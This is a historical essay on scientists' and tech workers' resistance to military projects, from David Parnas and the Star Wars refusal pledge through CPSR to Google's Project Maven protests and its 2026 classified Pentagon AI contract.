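On 23 March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The result was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down Soviet missiles in flight, which critics called Star Wars. It reunited physicists who had fallen out over Vietnam and drew computer scientists into the argument over weapons work. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, put the programme's cost at \$22 billion over eight years. Estimates for a finished system ranged from \$400 billion to \$800 billion.

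*Summer Study 1985* (1985), by the Eastport Study Group, a Pentagon advisory panel, described the task of missile defence. A missile is fragile and easy to see while its engines burn, but this lasts only a few minutes. It then releases about ten warheads, perhaps with decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The last chance to hit the warheads, as they re-enter the atmosphere, may last 40 seconds. Planners wanted a layer of defence for each stage. The weapons for the first stage had to be in orbit, where each could cover about 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface, so most of them would be out of range of any one launch site.

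Only computers could run such a battle. They would have to track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and check whether the weapon had hit. An earlier Pentagon study estimated that the program would need 6 to 10 million instructions. Engineers could test parts of the system and simulate the rest, but the panel accepted that nobody could test the whole system except in a war.

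### Parnas resigns from the computing panel

The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985) reported that the SDI office had asked nine scientists to join the panel at \$1,000 a day, including David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada. He resigned on 28 June 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* called this the first known resignation by a scientist working for the SDI office. Parnas had consulted for the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972 and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, and he did not oppose weapons work.

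With his letter, Parnas sent eight short essays, which he later published in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He began by explaining why all software is unreliable. In a bridge or an amplifier, a small change in the load or signal produces a small change in the result, so engineers can test a few cases and trust the ones in between. A program has too many separate states for anyone to test them all, and one wrong character can make it do something completely different. In practice, programmers make software reliable by letting people use it and correcting the errors that turn up.

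Parnas then argued that SDI ruled out this method. The programmers would not know how Soviet warheads and decoys behaved, and the Soviets could change them on the day of the attack. Nor could the programmers know which satellites and radio links would survive the first attacks. The program would have to meet strict deadlines with an unpredictable amount of work. Its first realistic trial would be the war itself, which would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. Parnas mentioned that programmers had left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam, but an SDI crew would have no time to debug the program during an attack.

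Parnas also assessed techniques that might make the project workable. Better programming methods reduced errors without eliminating them, and they worked best for people who had built something similar before, but nobody had built a system like SDI. The artificial intelligence of the day relied on rules of thumb collected from human experts, which made its programs even harder to predict. Mathematicians could prove that a program met its specification, but the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for SDI.

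Parnas concluded that even if the software were correct, the country could never be confident that it was, and would therefore have to keep its nuclear weapons. This claim is narrower than saying the system would fail, and much easier to defend.

In the last essay of his series, David Parnas wrote that several colleagues had told him they knew the missile-defence software could not be built but thought the project should continue because it might pay for good research. He asked whether that was honest, since the public was paying for a defence. He also pointed out that every member of the panel stood to profit if the programme continued.

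### The panel's reply

In their December 1985 report, the remaining members conceded that software of that size would contain errors and that the contractors' designs they had seen were probably not feasible. The contractors had planned the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an accessory that would account for less than 5 per cent of the cost.

The Eastport Study Group thought a different design would solve the problem. If each group of satellites fought largely on its own, the software would be simpler and one group's failure would not spread. They estimated that close coordination, which stops two weapons firing at the same target, would improve performance by only about 20 per cent. With the looser design, engineers could test a few groups and work out how the whole system would perform. The United States already judged its nuclear missiles this way. If a type of missile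 hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners assumed that about four in five would do so in a war.

The weak point in the case for decentralised designs is the assumption that failures are independent. Satellites running the same program would share its mistakes, and a Soviet decoy that fooled one group of satellites might fool them all. Parnas told a Senate subcommittee in December 1985 that his criticisms applied to decentralised designs too (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*).

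The panel also had a more modest goal than Reagan's. Its members wanted early versions to make enough interceptions to leave Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed, and did not expect near-perfect protection. A system with bugs might meet that goal. Parnas was judging SDI by what Reagan had promised, and the panel did not really answer him on that standard.

Other computer scientists were less polite about the critics. John McCarthy of Stanford, a founder of artificial intelligence, wrote in a letter of 31 July that they were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the anti-SDI cause. McCarthy (1985) pointed out that AT&T's telephone switching program had 50 million lines of code and had worked as soon as the company turned it on. Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice-president at Bell Laboratories, made the same comparison to the Senate. Parnas replied that the telephone system had been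 in heavy use for years and that no enemy was trying to make it fail.

### The refusal pledge

In May 1985 David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began a campaign against taking SDI money. The physicists John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another at the University of Illinois, and the two soon merged. The SDI office had been recruiting university scientists that spring and had received about 3,000 inquiries.

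The American Physical Society has published extracts from the pledge. The signers called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They were trying to deny SDI respectability more than labour. They argued that a university researcher who took the money would lend the university's name to a doubtful programme, just when its managers wanted prestigious institutions involved to impress Congress.

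| Date | Support for the pledge |
|---|---|
| End of September 1985 | 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois |
| October 1985 | More than 40 campuses, with a majority of the physics faculty at 12 |
| May 1986 | 3,700 faculty and 2,800 graduate students, with majorities in 59 physics departments |
| October 1986 | Nearly 7,000 people, including nearly 60 per cent of the faculty in 20 leading physics departments |

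The figures for October 1985 come from The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985), and those for May 1986 from Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The last row comes from a Christian Science Monitor article quoted alongside UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985). The 1986 counts are the organisers' own.

Engineers were less keen to sign. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell told Physics Today that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty were interested in SDI contracts. Some campaigners at Cornell had wanted to ban SDI research from the campus but gave up the idea. A vice-president of the university said they realised that a political test for research would be extremely hard to run and would set a dangerous precedent.

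Even a voluntary boycott troubled some people who disliked SDI. Jack Ruina shared the worries about the programme's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged "extreme caution" about restraining research or putting pressure on colleagues. Pressure also came from the Pentagon. Donald Hicks, a senior official there, told senators in July 1985 that he was not much interested in funding even basic research by people who spoke out against the department's aims.

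Scientists at government and industrial laboratories rarely chose who paid for their work, so for some, signing the pledge would have meant promising to resign. About a dozen scientists, including the Bell Laboratories physicist Pierre Hohenberg, instead sponsored a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research.

### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

In 1981 Severo Ornstein and other computer scientists at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, California, started a mailing list for colleagues worried about nuclear war. The following year the group became Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an early computing safety group. Its main message was that computers fail in ways their designers do not expect and should not make decisions that could start a war.

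Members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) disagreed about whether to call military computing wrong or only unworkable, and Lucy Suchman often led discussions of the question. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, wanted to concentrate on the limits of the technology, and CPSR mostly did so. That focus made Parnas a useful ally, although he did not share all of the group's objections to military computing. CPSR sold copies of his essays, and its Boston chapter filmed a debate at MIT in which he and Joseph Weizenbaum faced two members of the Eastport panel, Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz.

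CPSR wanted to limit the military's hold on computer science, which was harder than opposing one weapon. *Military direction of academic CS research*, a 1985 article, reported that the civilian National Science Foundation had funded most basic research in the field in 1976, but that the Defense Department had since overtaken it. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about \$1 billion on artificial intelligence and advanced computers over ten years. Its first projects were a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles.

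Ornstein, Smith and Suchman attacked the initiative in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984, arguing that artificial intelligence could act inappropriately in unforeseen situations. But many computer scientists supported it, including some of their colleagues at Xerox. Mark Stefik, for example, saw a chance to change the field's research for generations. Finn and DuPont write that DARPA's managers, who had long experience of funding academics, included the military projects to satisfy generals and Congress. A researcher could therefore regard the money as support for basic science. CPSR's members answered that the military's priorities would eventually determine what computer scientists studied.

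Physicists found it easier than computer professionals to agree about SDI. *Speaking as scientists*, which compares the two professions, attributes this partly to the kind of argument each could make. Physicists could appeal to natural laws that limit what a laser or a rocket can do. Computer professionals had no such laws for large programs and remained divided between theory and practical experience. The Pentagon's funding of so much of their research probably mattered too.

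### A narrow common ground

In the Vietnam years, physicists who agreed about the war had fallen out over whether to advise the Pentagon. The campaign against SDI united people who disagreed about weapons work in general, because they could all sign a pledge that covered a single programme. Bridger writes that older and younger scientists "finally found common cause", attacking SDI on both technical and moral grounds.

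A telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society shows how narrow the agreement was. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid a polling firm to conduct the survey and published the results in March 1986.

| Question | Opposed or negative | In favour or positive |
|---|---|---|
| SDI as a step in the right direction | 54% | 29% |
| Deploying a system | 62% | 23% |
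| Testing a system | 49% | 43% |
| Basic laboratory research | 21% | 77% |

More of the physicists surveyed approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine, the cruise missile and the Stealth bomber, so a campaign against all military research would have lost the support of many. The pledge concerned only SDI, but its signers hoped to persuade Congress not to support the programme. Most of the physicists surveyed favoured basic research on it, and their view was closer to the laboratory scientists' letter, which accepted exploratory research.

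Most physicists gave up little by signing the pledge. Simon Worden, an SDI official, pointed out that very little of the programme's research was basic science, so many signers were giving up money they would never have sought. Engineers who could expect contracts had more to lose.

The signers' agreement lasted as long as the campaign required. They did not have to choose between the technical and the moral case, unlike the microbiologists in 1968, whose agreement broke down when Salvador Luria called it a moral stand. Supporters of SDI formed a rival group, the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World, but they had never been part of the campaign. The group had roughly 90 members, including John Wheeler, a target of the 1972 protests, compared with the thousands who had signed.

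### Why the programme shrank

SDI found researchers despite the boycott. Companies and weapons laboratories did most of the work, and some academics carried on quietly. Charles reported in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that at Cornell, where the pledge began, the engineer J. R. Shealy used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals.

The campaign did more to damage the programme's reputation. Officials could no longer plausibly claim that scientists were nearly unanimous in its favour, which seems to have bothered them. When the American Physical Society held sessions on SDI in Washington in April 1986, two officials due to speak in the evening did not appear. Worden said the session looked like "an occasion to beat up on SDI".

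In 1987 the society published a study of directed-energy weapons, meaning powerful lasers and particle beams. *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*, in The Scientist, reported that the study panel had found too little progress to judge whether these weapons could ever work in a missile defence, and that an answer was a decade or more away. The study gave Congress a respectable reason to wait, and it came from a body that had not signed any pledge. But it did little harm to plans for an early system, because those relied on rockets that would destroy missiles by hitting them.

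Congress, which had more direct control, gave Reagan less than he asked for each year and kept SDI a research programme, much as the laboratory scientists' letter had urged. The critics probably helped by giving sceptical members technical arguments, though the cost and the 1972 treaty were reason enough for many of them. The budget still grew throughout Reagan's presidency, so neither the boycott nor the 1987 study can have reduced it by much.

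The end of the Cold War changed the programme most. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush gave up the aim of stopping a massive Soviet attack and asked for protection against a limited one. In May 1993 President Clinton's defence secretary, Les Aspin, ended SDI under that name and gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles. The scientists had helped to keep the system from being built in the 1980s, when the Soviet arsenal was still large, but they had much less to do with the programme's final reduction.

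### CPSR after the Cold War

The end of the Cold War also deprived CPSR of its main subject. The organisation peaked in 1988–89 with 3,100 paying members and 21 chapters. By 1991 it had 2,100 members, and its president, Eric Roberts, was writing to them about crises in its programme, finances and supply of activists. Foundations had stopped giving, and there was barely enough money for staff.

A new group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, rescued CPSR in 1990 with \$275,000 for work on civil liberties online. Some of CPSR's founders were uneasy. Ornstein thought it lacked the expertise to comment on most of these questions. Terry Winograd suggested splitting it into one organisation for civil liberties and another for left-wing computer professionals. The members did not split it, but many of the founders became less active or left.

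As part of this new work, CPSR wrote a report that the FBI credited when it dropped a plan to use its crime database to track people who had not been charged with anything. In 1994 CPSR also helped to launch the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which is still a leading privacy group. But CPSR's membership kept falling, to 1,800 in 1995, and the organization dissolved in May 2013.

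## AI researchers, autonomous weapons and Google's Project Maven, 2013–2026

Early in 2013, a few months before Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility dissolved, a group of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to seek an international ban on autonomous weapons. Later that year governments agreed to discuss the subject in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty they had used to ban blinding lasers.

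Campaigners against autonomous weapons had started early. According to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024), the main weapon of this kind in service until about 2015 was the Israeli Harpy. The Harpy is a drone that circles over an area, looks for an enemy radar and crashes into it.

### Letters, a boycott and a pledge

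In July 2015 AI researchers published an open letter against autonomous weapons. About 4,500 people working in AI and robotics had signed it by 2020. Diplomats learned from the letter that many of the people best able to build such weapons did not want to. The letter could not have put the weapons on the diplomatic agenda, because governments had agreed to discuss them two years earlier.

Belfield describes a campaign in which some researchers talked privately with diplomats in Geneva while campaigners released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny drones that hunt people down. Researchers sent another open letter when the talks moved from informal meetings to a formal group of government experts. In 2020, Belfield thought the campaign had made about as much progress as the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions had at a similar stage. Both of those led to treaties, although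 the United States, Russia and China never joined them.

A boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) got a quicker result. In April 2018, 50 researchers said they would not collaborate with any part of the university because they feared that one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with Hanwha Systems, a South Korean arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. The demand was narrow, and the university probably valued its foreign colleagues more than this one kind of research. It also gave up little, since it could still work with Hanwha on any weapon that left the decision to attack with a person.

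That year the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that had coordinated the open letters, collected signatures for a pledge. The signers promised neither to take part in nor to "support" making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, though nobody defined "support". They included DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, and its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, also signed, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a memoir by a former research scientist there (Turner, 2026).

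Meanwhile, armies and manufacturers were making the weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues counted at least 24 models of loitering munition, the class that includes the Harpy, in 16 countries. More than a dozen had specifications suggesting they could follow and attack an individual person. Russia and Ukraine were using loitering munitions in large numbers, but governments and manufacturers were often vague about whether the weapons had ever attacked without human oversight. Simmons-Edler and colleagues preferred a ban but thought the time to discuss a complete one was "increasingly in the past", so they proposed disclosure rules and a significant human presence on the battlefield. Pugwash's leaders had similarly shifted in the 1950s from seeking to abolish nuclear weapons to seeking to limit them.

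### Where machine-learning researchers disagreed

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey, run in September and October 2019, of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers emailed, 524 (17 per cent) answered at least some of the questions. Each respondent saw two of three kinds of military research, picked at random, and rated their support for other researchers in their country working on each, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). Those who opposed a kind of research then said what they would do if their own organisation took it up.

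| Kind of research | Mean rating | Strongly opposed | Opponents who would do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% | less than 1% |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% | 4% |
| Military logistics | 0.5 | 6% | 8% |

Researchers disagreed about surveillance, though their average rating was mildly negative. The strongly opposed fifth alone lowered the average by 0.4, so the rest, on average, leaned slightly in favour.

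A campaign against autonomous weapons could therefore recruit people who would have disagreed about most other military contracts. The pledge against Reagan's missile defence had united physicists in the same way, by focusing on a single programme. But the Pentagon was asking physicists to work on that programme, whereas in 2018 it mostly wanted AI companies to supply cloud computing, logistics and software for analysing intelligence. The letters against autonomous weapons did not rule out such work, so people who had signed them could still disagree sharply about whether it was acceptable.

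Of the respondents asked about autonomous weapons, 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on them. Saying this in a questionnaire is easier than doing it. Academics were also more likely than others to reply, and professors seldom have to choose between working on a military contract and losing their job.

### Project Maven reaches Google

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video with machine learning. Google became a subcontractor that year. Maven's software picked out objects such as vehicles and people in footage that analysts would otherwise have had to watch themselves. Analysts could use what it found to choose targets, but Maven was not an autonomous weapon because the software did not fire at anything.

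Most Google employees knew nothing about Project Maven. An organiser of the protest, who used the pseudonym Kim, told the writer Ben Tarnoff that the few who did know began objecting around September 2017. By January 2018, at least a dozen teams had heard of the project. Staff from several parts of the company, including DeepMind, took their concerns to the ethics compliance team and to Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business. When that failed, they described the project on Google's internal social network.

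Greene replied that Maven was strictly non-offensive. Employees who did not believe her wrote a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract. About a hundred people signed it on the first night, and a thousand had signed within a day. At a company meeting, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work asked what voice employees had apart from the question period. As Kim remembered it, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin answered, "Letting you ask that question is the voice that you have." Another five or six hundred people signed the letter that day.

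About 3,000 people had signed by the time The New York Times published the letter in April, and nearly 5,000 eventually did. In *Inside Google's Civil War*, Kowitt (2019) describes how the organisers raised Maven at every weekly company meeting, handed out stickers and kept a count of people who had resigned over it. Tarnoff puts the number who resigned in the dozens. One was Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whose work would have made later stages of the project possible.

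Outside Google, workers at Amazon, IBM and Microsoft also signed a petition against the contract. In May, Lucy Suchman and two other academics wrote an open letter supporting the Google employees, and Terry Winograd signed it. Suchman and Winograd had both been active in Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility in the 1980s. Winograd had also supervised the graduate work of Google's other founder, Larry Page, so executives could not easily dismiss him as someone who did not understand the company.

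Employees lost trust in Google's managers over what they had said about the contract, as well as over its ethics. The managers had told them that it was worth only \$9 million and was not part of any wider collaboration. On 12 April the news site Defense One reported that Maven was a pilot for further work with the Pentagon. Kim said that Google had expected the contract to grow to \$250 million a year and hoped it would help win JEDI, a military cloud contract worth \$10 billion. Employees also learned of plans for a system that would show analysts people, vehicles and buildings on a map in real time. Workers who accepted a small experiment in image recognition might well object to such a system.

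### Employees who wanted to keep the contract

Nobody counted the employees who supported Maven, and the best accounts of the dispute come from the project's opponents. Google and its parent company together had about 100,000 employees, roughly 95 per cent of whom did not sign the letter. Kowitt reports that the company considered the activists a small but vocal group who did not represent the staff at large. But the number of employees who did not sign a letter to the chief executive is poor evidence of how many agreed with him.

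Supporters of the contract argued much as JASON's members had about Vietnam. Organisers often heard colleagues say that if Google did not build the software, someone else would. Executives added that it was defensive and would help "our" military. That appeal worked badly in a company with offices all over the world. Kim said that many of the protesters came from countries where American forces had done great damage, and that even employees who did not want to cancel the contract disliked a newspaper article defending it on American national security grounds.

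Google held three long meetings on Maven, one each for its American, European and Asian offices. The managers divided people into small groups and asked for unpopular opinions too. According to Kim, they hoped some employees would defend the project, but nobody did. Supporters may have kept quiet because those around them opposed it.

Zhang and colleagues' survey of researchers gives a better idea of opinion in the field, though not at Google. It found that 59 per cent of respondents supported Google's later decision to leave Maven, 9 per cent opposed it, and the rest took neither side. Support for leaving was strong, considering that Maven was neither an autonomous weapon nor a purely logistical project. But respondents may have supported the decision because they thought Maven was wrong, or because they thought a company should listen to its staff.

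### Google withdraws

On 1 June 2018 Greene told a company meeting that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one expired. The organisers had not expected this, and some had been getting discouraged. The existing contract could still run until March 2019.

A few days later Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons whose "principal purpose" was to injure people or directly help injure them, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. These rules might not have excluded Maven, since the principal purpose of its software was arguably to analyze video. Google also kept doing other work for the military, such as cybersecurity. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI.

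Pichai later said, "We don't run the company by referendum." He said he had listened to the people building AI at Google. Many of them had signed the letter, so the two statements conflict less than they seem to. The protest is the best explanation for the decision, because management had defended the contract for months and expected it to grow, and no other reason for giving it up has become public.

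The employees had won a lot for people with no union and no formal say. They had asked Google to leave Project Maven, but they had no way to end the project itself.

### Maven without Google

The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Palantir came to supply its main system. The protest at Google therefore helped move the work to a firm that Belfield had noted was harder to embarrass.

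The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Newsweek reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a girls' school in Minab. Common Dreams reported that 168 children and staff were killed, while Newsweek reported that about 120 children were killed.

The software's share of the blame is still in dispute. Press reports citing American officials point to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir responded that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November.

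These explanations are compatible. Armies bombed the wrong buildings because of old information long before they had AI. But a thousand targets in a day is more than 40 an hour, and people working at that speed have less time to notice that a building has become a school. The average is not a measure of how long anyone spent on the Minab target, because many teams can work at once. Two years earlier, Simmons-Edler and colleagues had warned that a "human in the loop" was coming to mean a person who presses a button with little idea of what the software is doing or why.

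Maven reportedly ran Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. A company that supplies a model for secret work may never find out how it was used. Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in Minab, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

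The war bears out what Google employees feared in 2018, when executives assured them that Maven was not offensive. It is less clear whether leaving the project did any good. If Google had stayed, its engineers might have pressed for better checks on targets. But Google's 2026 contract gave it no veto over how the Pentagon used its models, which suggests that staying in Maven would not have given it much control either.

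### Google changes its rules

The employees who had organised against Maven soon had other disputes with management. In August 2018 they learned of a plan for a censored search engine in China, and two of them wrote that fighting such projects one at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In November, 20,000 people walked out over Google's handling of sexual harassment. The organisers disagreed about what to do next and broke into smaller groups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the Google walkout transformed tech workers into activists* (2019). One group campaigned against forced arbitration and another for contract workers.

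Google also made organising harder. In August 2019 it issued guidelines that discouraged political discussion on internal channels. Laura Nolan recalled that the company shut down many of its mailing lists and the internal social network, where the Maven protest had begun. Several prominent activists left that year, saying they had suffered retaliation, which Google denied. Meredith Whittaker, who had opposed Maven and helped lead the walkout, left after managers told her that her role would change significantly. Google fired four other activists in November 2019, accusing them of breaking its data-security rules. In April 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

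These disputes did Google little visible harm. The Los Angeles Times noted that the company had record revenue in the year after the walkout and that its workforce had grown by more than 20 per cent.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Hassabis, by then head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. Turner (2026), in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, compares this with two earlier promises. Hassabis had said that the 2014 sale agreement barred any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology, and he had signed the 2018 pledge. Yet he said after the change that "nothing's changed about our principles". He argued that Google had to work with democratic governments, and that the company would still check whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms.

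Turner replies that such a rule lets the company decide case by case, which the earlier principles were meant to prevent. The objection is strong, because after 2025 employees could no longer check a contract against a published list of things Google would not do, as they could in 2018, and could only dispute management's estimate of the benefits.

### The classified contract of 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Google was negotiating to put its Gemini models on the military's classified networks.

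Turner tried to stop the deal from inside. He did not think Google would care if a hundred ordinary engineers left, because the company depended on a few people it could not easily replace. So he concentrated on Dean, now Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act. Turner also spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal. It would have allowed uses such as missile defence, forbidden autonomous targeting without human control, and set up a review body whose advice management could overrule only if it disclosed doing so.

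Dean's one public act was to sign a legal brief in March supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, along with other employees of Google and OpenAI. The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that the brief reminded officials of 2018 and made some of them reluctant to rely on Google, because it might back out again. Eight years later, the Maven protest was still affecting the Pentagon's choice of suppliers, an indirect influence that a count of cancelled contracts would not include.

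The reluctance did not last. Over lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested to Dean that he head the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. Several senior managers assured him that Google would not sign a deal on the Pentagon's terms.

By late April the employees knew a deal was close. About 600 of them, including more than 18 senior staff, signed a letter to Pichai. "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power", they wrote, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They asked him to refuse all classified work, arguing that Google could neither see nor stop what the military did with its models in secret. They also wanted the company to disclose its existing military contracts and create an ethics board with employees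 on it.

Google signed anyway. The company made no internal announcement, and Turner found out late at night from a group chat. The contract allows "any lawful purpose" but says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lawyers think this wording does not bind the Pentagon, because "should not" expresses a wish. Much of what people would call mass surveillance is also legal in the United States, where agencies can buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, also concluded that Google would have to remove Gemini's built-in safeguards if they blocked a lawful use the government wanted.

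On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Management told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that the letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, but that many colleagues still had not heard of the contract. The organisers promised to continue, saying "Maven is not over" in a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*.

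Google withdrew from one military project that spring, a bid for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Turner gives the company credit for this but argues that while reviewers can reject a project that is plainly for weapons, they can't reject a particular use of Gemini on a classified network because nobody will consult them about it.

### People who left and people who stayed

Turner resigned in June 2026 and did not join a competitor. When he published his account, he knew of only one other person who had left because of the contract, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system. The headline of Collins (2026), *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, came from Mayrhofer's complaint about management.

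Dean left in August. Turner welcomed this as honouring the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public evidence linked the departure to the Pentagon. Dean may have had other reasons to leave. Beatrice Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) describes the departure as part of a wider upheaval at DeepMind, in which Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman.

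Two more researchers resigned in October. Sofia Liguori had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI for electricity grids. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the contract became public. She also objected to Google's work for Israel, and had come to think that racing to build general-purpose AI would do more harm than good. Andreas Kirsch was more concerned with oversight. According to 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, he told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little knowledge of them. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts under its AI principles and has safe channels for employees' concerns.

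The pledge divided people who had once agreed. Turner argues that a signer who continues to improve Gemini for a military that wants autonomous weapons is supporting them, and should explain, renounce the pledge or quit. A signer could answer that the contract says the models should not be used for autonomous weapons, and that staying gives some chance of enforcing this. Hassabis has defended having a seat "at the table" in general terms. Turner's best reply is that Hassabis had his seat throughout the negotiations, yet the employees' concerns did not produce one binding clause in the contract. The terms might have been worse without him, though Turner could imagine few worse ones.

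The campaigners outside Google did not help much either. Turner asked Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most cited scientists, and Stuart Russell, the best-known academic opponent of autonomous weapons, to speak out during the dispute over Anthropic. Bengio's office declined. Russell criticised the Pentagon at a conference but issued no statement afterwards. Both had signed a call for international limits on such weapons five months earlier. Unlike that general call, a statement in February 2026 would have put them in conflict with the American government.

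### Scarce talent and a united community

Belfield forecast in 2020 that AI researchers' influence would depend on whether skilled people stayed scarce and whether the community stayed united. In a 2019 interview that Belfield quotes, Hassabis advised researchers to "vote with their feet", saying that companies could not find enough of them, which gave each one a lot of power.

Most employees had less of that power by 2026. Belfield had expected the supply of researchers to grow as more students finished their doctorates, and thought workers would lose power if companies shifted from doing research to applying it. Laura Nolan gave Beatrice Nolan a different reason, saying that technology companies were cutting staff to pay for AI and hoped it might replace engineers altogether. Another interviewee, the anonymous DeepMind researcher, also thought automation, which AI researchers were helping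 to develop, had made protest harder.

A few people were still very hard to replace, which is why Turner's plan depended on Dean. He had considered a larger group, but thought Google could break it up by offering some members enough money to stay. The plan was never really tested. Nothing suggests that Dean threatened to leave before the contract was signed, and by August a resignation could no longer affect the negotiations.

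The evidence on cohesion is mixed. Nearly 5,000 people signed the 2018 letter and about 1,000 signed the one in 2026, when the company was much larger. The drop may have less to do with a loss of unity than with the closed mailing lists and the lack of any announcement, which would have kept some employees from hearing about the letter. The protesters also wanted different things. Turner signed the April letter although he did not think refusing all classified work was the right demand, and his own proposal would have permitted some of it. Liguori doubted that Google should be building this kind of AI at all.

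Management benefited from researchers' old agreement about autonomous weapons, because mentioning these weapons in the contract let it say that it shared the employees' main concern. Researchers had never agreed on the difficult questions of who would enforce the limit and what else the military could do.

Other changes would have weakened even a united staff. In 2018 the Pentagon needed Google's engineers to build a particular system, and an engineer like Laura Nolan could withhold work it depended on. By 2026 the engineers had already built Gemini for general use, and the military could use the same model. The government had also become willing to punish companies that refused. The Pentagon had just shown with Anthropic that it could threaten a company's business, which was more than the embarrassment and some resignations that employees could threaten Pichai with.

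The third change was that the Pentagon had other suppliers, so employees no longer had the veto that Belfield had attributed to them. Seven other companies accepted agreements alongside Google, so a refusal by Google's staff would have kept Google out without denying the military anything. Supporters of working with armed forces turned out to be the more united side, as Belfield had warned they might.

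Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. He thinks an early refusal by Google might have encouraged OpenAI to join it and Anthropic, and that three leading companies would have been much harder to punish than one. That is plausible, but managers at competing firms would have had to trust each other while each negotiated in secret.

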